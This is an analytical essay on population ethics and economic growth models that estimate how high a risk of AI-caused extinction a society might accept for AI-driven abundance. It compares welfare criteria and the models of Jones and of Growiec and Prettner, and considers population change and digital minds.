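# Population ethics and the extinction risk worth taking for AI abundance

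## The gamble and the criteria that judge it

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. Having a child is such a choice, and so is letting the climate change until the Earth can support fewer people. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might make people far richer, lengthen their lives and allow many more of them to live, but it might also kill everyone. Since 2023 some economists have studied how high a probability of extinction a society should accept in exchange for the good outcome.

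How much extinction risk is worth taking for AI abundance depends in large part on how we value people who do not exist yet. If AI leads to ten times as many people, economic data can't settle whether the additional lives are a benefit, or how large a benefit. That requires a criterion, a rule that ranks possible futures by who lives in them and how well they live. Philosophers have proposed several criteria, which lead to very different conclusions about this gamble.

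### The break-even risk

Suppose a society must either deploy a powerful AI or do without it for good. Deployment kills everyone with probability δ. With probability 1 − δ it brings AI abundance, a future in which people survive and consume more, live longer or become more numerous. The economist Jones (2023) uses a one-off gamble of this form in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where all the danger comes when the AI is first deployed. Real governments and companies can also wait, or spend money to make the AI safer. Jones grants this, and suggests that the calculation applies once waiting no longer reduces the risk.

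To compare a gamble with a sure thing, economists usually take its expected value: they multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Write V for the value of an outcome under some criterion. Deployment is then worth

(1 − δ) × V(abundance) + δ × V(extinction)

and doing without the AI is worth V(no AI). Set V(extinction) at zero for the moment. The two options are equally good when (1 − δ) × V(abundance) = V(no AI), and solving for δ gives the acceptable extinction risk, δ*:

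δ* = 1 − V(no AI) / V(abundance)

Deployment is the better option only when the extinction risk is below δ*. If life without AI is worth 40 and abundance is worth 50, δ* is 20%. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two values, so the choice of units doesn't affect it. If abundance is worth 100 instead, the cutoff rises to 60%, and at 200 it reaches 80%. Each doubling halves the minimum chance of survival that the society should insist on, which is why a criterion that puts a huge value on a large population can justify frightening risks.

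When extinction has some value other than zero, the same algebra gives

δ* = [V(abundance) − V(no AI)] / [V(abundance) − V(extinction)]

The numerator is what the society gains if the gamble succeeds, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst outcomes. With life without AI still valued at 40 and abundance at 50, counting extinction as −10 lowers the cutoff to about 17%, and counting it as +10 raises it to 25%. The formula assumes that abundance is better than life without AI and that extinction is worse. If extinction is worse but abundance is no improvement, no risk is worth taking. If abundance is an improvement and extinction is no worse than life without AI, any risk is worth taking.

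*Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) discusses writers who think human extinction might be good, mostly because of what people do to animals. The economists set such views aside and assign extinction a value of zero.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to treating life without AI as the safe option, since about 170,000 people die every day and other technologies also threaten the species. The objection is fair, because V(no AI) is also an expected value. The more dangerous the world is without AI, the lower V(no AI) is and the higher δ* becomes.

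### Welfare, its zero, and caution

All these values depend on welfare, which is how well a life goes for the person living it. The cutoff requires a welfare scale with a zero and with meaningful differences, so that a rise from 1 to 3 is twice as large as a rise from 3 to 4. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, follows the usual convention and assigns zero to a neutral life, one that is neither better nor worse for the person living it than a life without any experiences. A life above zero is, overall, worth living.

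Economists set the zero point for welfare differently. Jones assigns zero to being dead, then adds a constant to the welfare of the living because his formula would otherwise make death preferable to life. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also assign zero to death, and they set living people's welfare to zero at a minimum subsistence level of consumption.

The cutoff δ* depends on where the zero of welfare is set. Many economic questions don't depend on this choice, because adding the same amount to everyone's welfare doesn't change the ranking of two policies for the same people. But if the zero in the earlier example moves down by 50 points, the two futures are worth 90 and 100 instead of 40 and 50, and δ* drops from 20% to 10%. The cutoff falls because AI still adds 10 points while the society has more to lose.

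Using expected value assumes risk neutrality, which means being indifferent between 50 for certain and even odds of 0 or 100. A bit more caution seems reasonable when the bad outcome is the end of humanity. A planner who judged each outcome by the square root of its value would accept only about an 11% risk in the example where the risk-neutral planner accepts 20%. Jones raises a related worry. His planner sees no difference between losing a tenth of the population for certain and a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people feel that the second is worse and would want a lower cutoff.

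There is also a technical argument against risk neutrality. Mogensen points out that the standard axioms of rational choice, when extended to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, require utility to have an upper and a lower limit. Total welfare seems to have no limit, since there could always be more people, so a rational planner cannot be risk-neutral about it at every scale. Mogensen allows that risk neutrality might still be a good enough approximation even for stakes as large as human survival. The economic models mostly assume risk neutrality, so a more cautious planner should treat their cutoffs as upper limits.

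### Five criteria

Welfare economics usually compares policies for a fixed set of people. If there are N people under every policy, total welfare is N times average welfare, so both measures rank the policies the same way and nobody needs to choose between them. When policies change the number of people, the two measures can rank them differently. Greaves's *Population axiology* makes the general point that a ranking for a fixed population is compatible with many different rankings for populations that vary, and doesn't determine which of them is right.

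The AI gamble could change how many people ever live, since abundance may add people and extinction would remove everyone who would have lived later. Even if abundance left the population unchanged, the planner would still have to compare a populated world with an empty one.

Under total utilitarianism the best future has the largest sum of welfare. With N people at an average welfare of w,

V = N × w

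An extra person improves the world by however much welfare their life contains, provided nobody else loses by it.

Average utilitarianism drops the N:

V = w

Under average utilitarianism, an extra person improves the world only by being better off than the average or by making others better off. An empty world has no average, so assigning extinction a value of zero is a separate convention. It also matters a good deal whether the average covers the people alive at one time or everyone who ever lives.

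Growiec and Prettner treat total and average welfare as two ends of one scale. They multiply average welfare by population size raised to a power ν, the number weight. Setting ν to 1 gives the total, setting it to 0 gives the average over people alive at a given time, and values in between give population size partial weight.

Critical-level utilitarianism keeps the sum but sets a bar, α, that each life has to clear:

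V = N × (w − α)

An extra person improves the world only if their welfare is above α. If α is 2, someone with a welfare of 5 adds 3 to the value of the world. Someone with a welfare of 1 subtracts 1, even though their welfare is above zero and they are glad to be alive. When α is zero, the criterion is the same as total utilitarianism.

A variable-value view is a compromise between total and average:

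V = w × g(N)

The function g rises with the number of people, but more and more slowly, towards a ceiling. Extra people at a good level of welfare therefore add value, but less of it the more people there are. The view behaves much like total utilitarianism in a small population, where g is close to a straight line, and much like average utilitarianism in a very large one, where g is nearly flat. What counts as small depends on the choice of g, which the idea itself doesn't determine.

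Person-affecting views start from another thought, that the point of morality is to make people happy and that there is no moral gain in making happy people. The simplest version is

V = the sum of the welfare of everyone who exists whichever option the society chooses

so the creation of new people has no weight. Greaves distinguishes several relatives of this view. Some of them count the people who exist now, others the people who will in fact exist, and others compare how far each person falls short of the best life they could have had. In the AI gamble the people who exist whatever happens are, near enough, the people alive today. Bostrom applies the break-even calculation to them directly, with expected years of remaining life in the place of V.

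All five have consequences that most people find hard to accept, and Greaves describes proofs that no criterion can avoid every one of them.

The criteria also differ in whether past lives can affect the cutoff. Philosophers generally mean these formulas to cover everyone who ever lives, including the dead. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, distinguish additive criteria, which value a world as a sum of separate contributions, from non-additive ones. The total and critical-level views are additive, while the average and variable-value views are not. Under an additive criterion, past lives add the same amount to all three outcomes of the gamble, and the general formula subtracts it out. The short formula does not, so anyone using it has to count welfare from the decision onwards. Past lives don't cancel out under the average view, so they can move the cutoff.

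### The rich case and the crowded case

Two simple examples let us compare the criteria on the same numbers. Without AI, there are 10 billion people at a welfare of 6. If the AI works, there are 100 billion people, and the examples differ in how well those people live.

| Outcome | People | Welfare per person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 billion | 6 |
| Abundance, rich case | 100 billion | 6.9 |
| Abundance, crowded case | 100 billion | 1 |
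| Extinction | none | value set at 0 |

Everyone in a given outcome is equally well off, all lives are the same length, and welfare counts from the moment of the decision. The 10 billion are alive at that moment, so they exist whatever the society chooses. The other 90 billion will live only if the society deploys the AI and the AI does not cause extinction.

The welfare levels come from a formula in Jones's growth model, 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption per person as a multiple of the present American average. The formula gives 1 at a sixth of today's American consumption, 6 at today's level, and 6.9 at ten times that level. It never exceeds 7, however much consumption rises. This is why welfare per person grows so little in the rich case compared with the number of people.

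The low end of this scale is somewhat doubtful. The formula reaches zero at a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year on the $40,000 that Jones uses. A great many people live on less than that today, and few of them would agree that their lives are worth nothing to them. The formula also conflicts with an argument Jones cites, that a year of life should never be worth less than the year's consumption, since anyone would give up their consumption to stay alive and consume it. At a sixth of American consumption, the formula values a year of life at only a sixth of the year's consumption. So the crowded case is better read as a stipulation that 100 billion people have lives a little better than neutral, rather than as a forecast of how people on that income would feel.

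In the rich case, people are both more numerous and better off, so abundance is an improvement on both the total and average views, which differ only on how large it is. In the crowded case, total welfare is higher than without AI but average welfare is far lower, so the criteria can differ on whether abundance is worth any risk of extinction.

### Extinction and other catastrophes

The δ in these formulas is a probability of extinction. Writers on AI risk often mean the wider category of existential catastrophe, which also includes disasters that people survive. Examples in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) include a war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Greaves also argues that human extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial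 point of view if intelligent, sentient successors replaced *Homo sapiens* and lived well. For anyone who counts the welfare of such successors, V(extinction) is above zero.

A catastrophe that people survive needs its own term in the calculation. Suppose deployment also carries a probability ε of some permanent dystopia with value V(dystopia). With extinction at zero, the acceptable extinction risk becomes

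δ* = 1 − V(no AI) / V(abundance) − ε × [1 − V(dystopia) / V(abundance)]

If the dystopia is exactly as bad as extinction, each percentage point of its probability lowers the acceptable extinction risk by one point. If its victims have lives below zero, the reduction is larger. In the example with 40 and 50, a 5% chance of a dystopia worth −50 lowers the cutoff from 20% to 10%.

This matters when people compare δ* with published estimates of the danger. Growiec and Prettner, for instance, define p(doom), the popular name for the probability of an AI disaster, to include permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A p(doom) of 10% might therefore be nearly all extinction risk, or mostly the risk that people survive but permanently lose control of their future, and we could judge the gamble quite differently in the two cases.

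## How growth models compute the acceptable risk

To calculate δ*, we need to value the future with AI and the future without it. Economists do this with growth models, which project consumption per person over time and convert it into welfare. The simplest models hold the population constant for as long as people survive, so total utilitarianism and averaging welfare over the people alive at each time give the same cutoff. That leaves the economic question of how much extra consumption improves people's lives.

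Jones works through two such models in the 2023 working paper, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published a year later as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

### The value of a year of life

Both models use flow utility, u(c), which is a person's welfare per year as a function of consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

As before, c is a multiple of today's average American consumption. The curvature γ determines how fast extra consumption loses value. When someone's consumption doubles, the value to them of one more dollar halves if γ is 1 (which economists call log utility), falls to a quarter if γ is 2, and to an eighth if γ is 3. Jones adds the constant ū to make life preferable to death.

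We can estimate ū from how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death, but not from how they otherwise spend or save, since adding a constant to welfare changes none of those other choices. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a value of a statistical life of $10 million for the United States. This means that 100,000 people who each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death would each pay $100 to remove it. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million comes to about $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that the average American consumes in a year.

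In the model, that multiple is

v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c) × c]

where u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts welfare into consumption, and dividing by c expresses the result as a multiple of what the person consumes in a year. Jones picks ū so that v is 6 at today's American consumption. This makes ū equal to 6 with log utility, 7 with γ = 2, and 6.5 with γ = 3. In each case the flow utility of an average American today is also 6.

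The parameter ū also fixes the consumption level at which a life is worth nothing to the person living it, and we can infer little about that level from the evidence on small risks to Americans. The level is about $100 a year with log utility, the $5,700 mentioned earlier with γ = 2, and about $11,000 with γ = 3. The γ = 3 version may describe an average American's choices reasonably well, but it would imply that a large part of humanity have lives worth less than nothing to them.

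### How long to run the AI

In Jones's simpler model, society chooses how many years, T, to use a dangerous AI. During use, consumption grows at a yearly rate g and everyone faces a risk of extinction at rate δ, which here is a yearly rate, not the one-off probability defined earlier. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). The model treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever, so T is closer to an amount of AI than to a length of time.

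One more year of use risks losing u(c) with probability δ. It also adds g × c to consumption, which is worth g × c × u′(c). The planner should continue until the expected loss equals the gain, which happens when

v(c) = g / δ

Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%, so g/δ is 10. Today a year of life is worth six years of consumption, which is less than 10, so the planner starts using the AI. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and the planner stops using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

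With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10% a year, this takes 40 years of use, and the chance of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. The total is less than 40% because each year's 1% risk applies only if humanity has survived until then. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. With γ = 3, the planner accepts about 2%.

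These are the risks the planner would choose, but the maximum it would accept is higher. If the only options were a 55-fold increase in consumption or no increase, flow utility would be 10 with the increase and 6 without it, so the log-utility planner would accept a risk of up to 40%. The γ = 2 planner, choosing between 57% more consumption and no increase, would accept up to 5.7%. The γ = 2 planner has surprisingly little to gain, since choosing the best amount of AI raises expected flow utility only from 6 to 6.08.

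The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk, and Jones calls his two values for it, 1% and 2%, "completely made up". At 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on under any of the three curvatures. The planner's decision changes at a yearly risk of 1.67%.

Under log utility, making the AI safer can raise the total risk of extinction. If the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk rises from 33% to 50%. The planner keeps accepting the yearly risk until people consume more than a million times as much as Americans do today. The planner with γ = 2 would stop the safer AI after 11 years, at a total risk of about 5%. I read the 140-year run as evidence against log utility at extreme levels of wealth, since hardly anyone with a million times today's consumption would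 risk their life to get richer.

In Jones's simple model, a given rise in consumption always carries the same total risk, so going more slowly doesn't make it safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes state hazard, which builds up for as long as a dangerous system exists, from step hazard, which comes with each advance in capability. Jones's simple model in effect has only step hazard. In Gan's model, safety research lowers the hazard of every later system, so time spent on it can make the same advance less dangerous, but the state hazard of existing systems keeps building up in the meantime.

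### The one-time gamble

The second model is the one-off gamble behind the break-even formula, so δ is again a single probability. If people survive, consumption grows faster forever. The planner sums everyone's flow utility over all future years, giving less weight to later years.

How much less depends on the effective discount rate, r. This is the rate ρ at which the planner discounts future welfare, minus the rate n at which the population grows, to the extent that the criterion counts additional people:

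r = ρ − n

If each person's welfare counts for 3% less each year but the population grows by 1%, total welfare counts for 2% less each year. Jones expresses this net discount rate, r, in terms of birth and death rates and sets it to 2%. If the population is constant, the discount rate before population growth, ρ, is also 2%.

For γ = 2, flow utility is ū − 1/c. Consumption starts at 1 and grows at rate g, so 1/c shrinks at rate g. Adding up the discounted utilities gives welfare per person of

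V = ū/r − 1/(r + g)

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone had unlimited consumption from the start. The second is how far people fall short of that because they have to wait for growth. In the baseline, ū is 7, and growth is 2% without AI and 10% with it:

V(no AI) = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

V(AI) = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

δ* = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%

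Since a year at today's American standard of living is worth 6, the future without AI is worth about 54 such years per person after discounting. Growing five times faster forever would add less than three more, so a society should risk extinction for it only if the odds of survival are good.

The discount rate affects the cutoff less than one might expect. The cutoff is 3.5% with a discount rate of 1%, and 5.7% with a rate of 4%. The baseline assumes that AI doesn't change death rates. If AI makes people live much longer, the cutoffs are several times higher.

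### Why curvature matters so much

The cutoff changes a great deal with γ, as this table shows. The row for γ = 1.5 applies the same model to a value that Jones doesn't tabulate.

| Curvature γ | Upper limit on flow utility (an average American today has 6) | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
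| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The last column describes a singularity, in which the AI makes consumption infinite as soon as society adopts it. When γ is above 1, even infinite consumption yields only finite welfare, because flow utility cannot exceed ū. With γ = 2, an average American already gets 6 units of flow utility out of a maximum of 7. With γ = 1.01, the maximum is 106, so almost all the welfare that wealth could bring is still to come.

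For a singularity with γ = 2, the cutoff is the product of two fractions. The first is 1/7, the share of maximum welfare that people still lack. If consumption stayed at today's level forever without AI, they would accept a risk of up to 1 in 7, or about 14%, to get the rest. But consumption grows without AI too, and at 2% growth and 2% discounting, that growth provides half of the missing welfare. The second fraction is therefore 1/2, and the cutoff is 1/14, the 7.1% in the table.

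For a society that will keep growing, AI mostly brings forward consumption that people would reach later anyway. People reach ten times today's American consumption in 23 years at 10% growth and in 115 years at 2%. The AI's advantage is largest about 20 years after adoption, when flow utility is 6.87 with it and 6.33 without it. The gap then shrinks because flow utility approaches 7 in both societies. Jones gives the example of people who already have several televisions and need more years to enjoy them rather than another one.

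In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that 10% growth would be just as good as a singularity. That's roughly true when γ is 2 or 3, where both cutoffs for acceptable risk are small, but not near log utility, where going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff from 35% to 93%.

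At γ = 1 or below, flow utility has no upper limit, and the cutoff for a singularity is 100%. The planner would take any gamble that left some chance of survival. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics works with γ above 1. I think that's a reasonable response, but nobody has observed how people with a thousand times today's American consumption trade money against survival. The upper limit on flow utility is an extrapolation from much smaller differences in wealth.

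Economists usually call γ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, but the planner here is risk-neutral about welfare. A higher γ makes the planner reject the gamble because extra consumption adds less to people's welfare, not because the planner is especially averse to extinction.

### Whose consumption, and how soon

The baseline describes a society where everyone consumes as much as an average American. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ = 2, the cutoff works out to 10% for people who consume half as much as the average American and 2.4% for people who consume twice as much, compared with 4.9% in the baseline.

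Extinction would kill both groups, so society has to settle on one level of risk. If half the population were at the lower consumption level and half at the higher one, with everyone's consumption growing at the same rate, a planner who added up their welfare would accept a risk of 6.1%. The richer half would consider that too high, while the poorer half would accept more. A similar conflict could arise because the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, as Jones says in SIEPR's article.

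The cutoff also depends on the value of a statistical life, which Jones varies between $5 million and $15 million in simulations. In the one-time gamble, making a year of life worth three years of consumption instead of six raises the cutoff to 8.7%, and making it worth nine lowers it to 3.4%. This range is fairly wide, but much narrower than the range from changing γ.

AI may also not deliver 10% growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth may well accelerate but that "weak links", the tasks that machines can't yet do, will probably delay the large gains. If AI raised growth only to 4%, the baseline cutoff would be 2.5%. If growth reached 10% only after 20years, while the danger came at the start, the cutoff would be 2.3%. Jones warns that weak links may also bring the risks sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. So the 4.9% cutoff looks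 generous, at least if AI does nothing for health.

### Why Growiec and Prettner get much lower cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner ask nearly the same question and get some startlingly different answers. In the April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)*, they compare 1.75% growth without AI to growth of between 5% and 40% with it. A misaligned AI kills everyone at once, and a well-aligned one makes the economy grow at the higher rate forever. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner tolerates a 45% risk of immediate extinction under log utility, but only 0.28% with a curvature of 1.5 and about 0.0012%, or 1 in 87,000, with a curvature of 2. (One passage in their text prints the figure for 1.5 as 0.0028%. Their table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%, and they use 0.28% in their discussion.)

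With the same growth and discount rates, Jones's model gives a cutoff of 16% for a curvature of 1.5 and 7.8% for a curvature of 2. The two models' cutoffs differ by a factor of more than 50 in one case and more than 6,000 in the other. Faster growth can't explain the difference, since both calculations use the same rates.

The explanation is where the two models put zero. Growiec and Prettner put it at subsistence, and they measure consumption, C, in multiples of that level. With a curvature of 2, their flow utility is

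u(C) = 1 − 1/C

This is the same curve as Jones's 7 − 1/c, apart from the units, if average American consumption is seven times subsistence. But Growiec and Prettner's results require a much larger multiple. Their cutoffs under log utility depend only on the growth rates, the discount rate and today's C, so we can solve for C, which is about 47,000. The cutoffs for curvatures of 1.5 and 2 fit the same value.

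A value of 47,000 is about what we'd get by entering American consumption per person in dollars and treating one dollar a year as subsistence, though nobody can live on that. This matters little under log utility, where it makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption. With a curvature of 2, though, it makes a year of life worth 47,000 years of consumption, or roughly $2 billion. People would then already have 99.998% of the welfare that wealth could give them, so they wouldn't risk their lives for more.

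The next table shows how much the cutoffs depend on this number. Growth stays at 30% and discounting at 3%, while the subsistence level is set first to $1,000 a year and then to the level that makes a year of life worth six years of consumption.

| Curvature | Published cutoff | Value of a year of life that it implies, in years of consumption | Cutoff if subsistence is $1,000 | Cutoff if a year of life is worth 6 |
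|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 68% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 9.1% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 47,000 | 1.2% | 7.8% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. The recalculated figures don't support a conclusion that strong, because a risk of 9% or 16% is far from almost completely safe. Growiec and Prettner's more general finding holds up, since the cutoff drops sharply once flow utility has an upper limit.

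Neither way of setting zero is fully satisfactory. If we set it at $1,000 a year with a curvature of 2, a year of an average American's life is worth 46 years of consumption, far more than people's behaviour suggests. If we match the behaviour, as Jones does, lives below several thousand dollars a year count as worse than nothing. At this curvature, no single constant can both match behaviour and count those lives as worth living. For a constant population that starts out at American living standards, I'd trust the version that matches behaviour, because nobody in the model comes close to subsistence. That reason no longer holds if AI abundance means adding billions of people at low consumption.

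### Extinction that comes later

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that makes everyone richer and then certainly kills them at a known date. They calculate how far away that date must be for the planner to accept the deal. At 30% growth and 3% discounting, the date must be at least 42 years away under log utility, 196 years with a curvature of 1.5 and 379 years with a curvature of 2.

With an upper limit on flow utility, these dates are nearly equivalent to the immediate-risk cutoffs. At a 3% discount rate, welfare more than 196 years from now makes up about 0.28% of the total. Losing all of it for certain is therefore as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything today. The same reasoning applies to Jones's baseline, where the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 152 years after the AI arrived.

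Greater patience raises the tolerated risk under log utility but can lower it when flow utility has an upper limit. With log utility and 30% growth, lowering Growiec and Prettner's discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the tolerated immediate risk from 34% to 88%, because the advantage of faster growth increases forever. They describe this as a general result, but their figures for a curvature of 1.5 mostly show the opposite. There, the tolerated risk falls from 0.28% to 0.08% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. When flow utility has an upper limit, ordinary growth eventually brings it close to that limit too, so a patient planner has less reason to hurry.

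With a curvature of 1.5 and 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% also pushes the tolerated extinction date back from 196 years to more than 3,500. Nearly everyone who would die at either date has not been born yet, so the choice of discount rate is also a decision about how much their lives count.

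## Where a larger population would come from, and who counts in it

The growth models so far have kept the population constant. AI could enlarge it by reducing deaths, leading people to have more children, making it possible to live beyond Earth, or adding minds that run on computers. If additional people count in full, as they do under total utilitarianism, these changes can affect the acceptable extinction risk far more than faster growth in consumption does.

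### Fewer deaths or more births

In Jones's second model, people die at a yearly rate m and new people arrive at a yearly rate b, so the population grows at the rate

n = b − m

Without AI, m is 1%, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The population is constant if b is also 1%. Now suppose AI halves m to 0.5%. Life expectancy doubles to 200 years, the population grows by 0.5% a year, and the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. With γ = 2 and 10% consumption growth,

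V(AI) = 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458

The future without AI is still worth 325, so δ* is 1 − 325/458, or 29%, compared with 4.9% when mortality stayed the same. Jones's cutoffs for other curvatures also rise a lot.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth, mortality unchanged | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 30% |
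| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 27% |

Curvature makes little difference between the last two rows because most of the gain doesn't come from consumption. Lowering the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5% increases the discounted number of years people live by a third. A planner would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction for that gain, even if nobody got any richer. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units" because both change how much life there is.

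Mortality affects the formula only through n. If AI left mortality unchanged and raised the birth rate to 1.5%, n would again be 0.5% and the cutoff would again be 29%, though nobody would live any longer. In SIEPR's article, Jones explains the result by saying that people would gamble for a chance to live to 200. That explanation fits a planner who ignores births and discounts at 1%, which the formula also allows because Jones fixes only the difference ρ − b, at 1%. The whole gain then goes to people alive today, whose longer lives are also central to Bostrom's calculation.

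Keeping b at 1% while people live twice as long is a strong assumption, because it implies about four children per woman instead of two and a population that grows forever. Jones gives another example to show that his argument doesn't depend on it. Suppose 100 million people are born every year and each lives for exactly 100 years, so 10 billion are alive at any time. If people live 200 years instead and births stay the same, the population eventually doubles to 20 billion. With no discounting and the same welfare per year, a total utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for this.

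The population would take a century to double, however, because the additional people are those who would otherwise have died in the meantime. At a 2% discount rate, the acceptable risk in this example is 30%. That's close to the 29% in the main model, so Jones is right that the baseline result doesn't require permanent population growth.

Permanent population growth matters much more when the planner discounts less. Jones also sets ρ − b to −0.45%, which makes the effective discount rate 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with AI and halved mortality. If AI also makes consumption infinite, the γ = 2 planner accepts a 91% risk, compared with 3.1% when mortality doesn't change. But at a rate of 0.05%, half the value of the future lies more than 1,386 years away, when the population would be about a thousand times larger than today. If the population stopped growing after doubling, the planner would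 accept a 42% risk.

### The population without AI

AI can also add people by preventing a decline. Suppose the population would shrink by 0.5% a year without AI, and AI merely keeps it constant. The effective discount rate without AI is then 2.5%, and

V(no AI) = 7/0.025 − 1/(0.025 + 0.02) = 258

The future with AI is worth 341.7, as in the baseline, so the total view's cutoff is about 25%. If AI stopped the decline but did not raise consumption growth, the cutoff would still be 21%.

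Most demographers expect a decline, though not immediately. In 2024, the United Nations projected that the population would rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly by 2100 (reproduced in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*, 2024). The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project an earlier peak, in 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They think humanity probably fell below replacement fertility this year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

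Projections beyond 2100 are rarer and vary widely. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes new projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In the central scenario, the population falls by 58% between 2100 and 2300 (roughly 0.4% a year), to about 4.2 billion. Other scenarios end with anywhere from 1 billion to more than 15 billion people. *Long-term population projections* (2024) also includes scenarios in which fertility recovers, so the population won't necessarily shrink, even without AI.

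The date at which the decline begins matters because the planner discounts later losses. The next table otherwise keeps the baseline assumptions.

| Population without AI | Population with AI | Total view's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 4.9% |
| Shrinks 0.5% a year from now on | Constant | 25% |
| Constant until 2056, then shrinks 0.5% a year | Constant | 16% |
| Constant until 2100, then shrinks 0.5% a year | Constant | 9.5% |
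| Constant | Shrinks 0.5% a year from now on | No risk is acceptable |

A shrinking population might also slow economic growth, because fewer people would produce new ideas. Jones suggests in SIEPR's article that this may be less of a problem if machines can create ideas. In the case where the population starts shrinking now, the cutoff would rise from 25% to 30% if, without AI, consumption also stopped growing.

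The last row of the table covers the possibility that AI might reduce births. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) lists AI among the changes that could affect fertility, but doesn't specify whether it would raise or lower it. AI could make raising children cheaper and easier, or it could give people more appealing things to do. If AI lowered population growth by half a percentage point, a total utilitarian would reject it even with no extinction risk and 10% consumption growth. If it halved mortality but also lowered the birth rate by half a point, the two effects would cancel and the cutoff would return to 4.9%. An estimate that includes the medical benefits of AI but holds births constant could therefore be far too high.

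### Settlement beyond Earth

Earth can support only so many people, so very large human populations would probably require settling other planets or building habitats in space. How much such growth adds to the acceptable risk depends on when it happens and how much the planner discounts the future.

Suppose AI makes settlement possible and the population becomes ten times larger 200 years from now, while a society without AI never leaves Earth. At a 2% discount rate, the baseline cutoff rises from 4.9% to 19%. If settlement comes after 500 years, the cutoff stays at 4.9%, because the planner gives almost no weight to anything so distant. At a 0.2% discount rate, the same settlement after 500 years raises the cutoff from 1% to 77%.

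These figures include the whole settled population as a gain from AI. If people would eventually settle space without AI, then AI only makes settlement happen sooner, and a patient planner would accept much less risk for that.

### Digital minds

Computers could add minds much faster than people can have children. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and others about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that such minds are possible in principle and 50% likely that someone will create one by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

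These digital minds would increase the value of AI abundance only if they have welfare, which most respondents think requires subjective experience. Their lives must also go well on the same scale as ours. Respondents were divided on whether digital minds' welfare would be positive overall, but leaned slightly towards yes. Finally, the criterion must give their welfare the same weight as equal human welfare, or at least some weight.

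We might also need to know how many digital minds there are. Shiller (2026) points out in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that one model on one group of chips could hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. Total utilitarianism doesn't need to decide whether that is one mind or a hundred if we know the total welfare, but a critical-level view does, because it subtracts the critical level from each mind's welfare before adding up the results. With a critical level of 2, one mind with a welfare of 100 adds 98 to the value of the world, but a hundred minds with a welfare of 1 each reduce it by 100.

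Forecasts of the number differ by many orders of magnitude, partly because they count different things:

- Shiller's median estimate, based on likely uses, is about 250 million digital minds in 2035 and 870 million in 2045. It counts systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious.
- Caviola and Saad's median respondent expected digital minds to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and of a trillion within ten. The question assumed that someone creates the first one by 2040 using machine learning.
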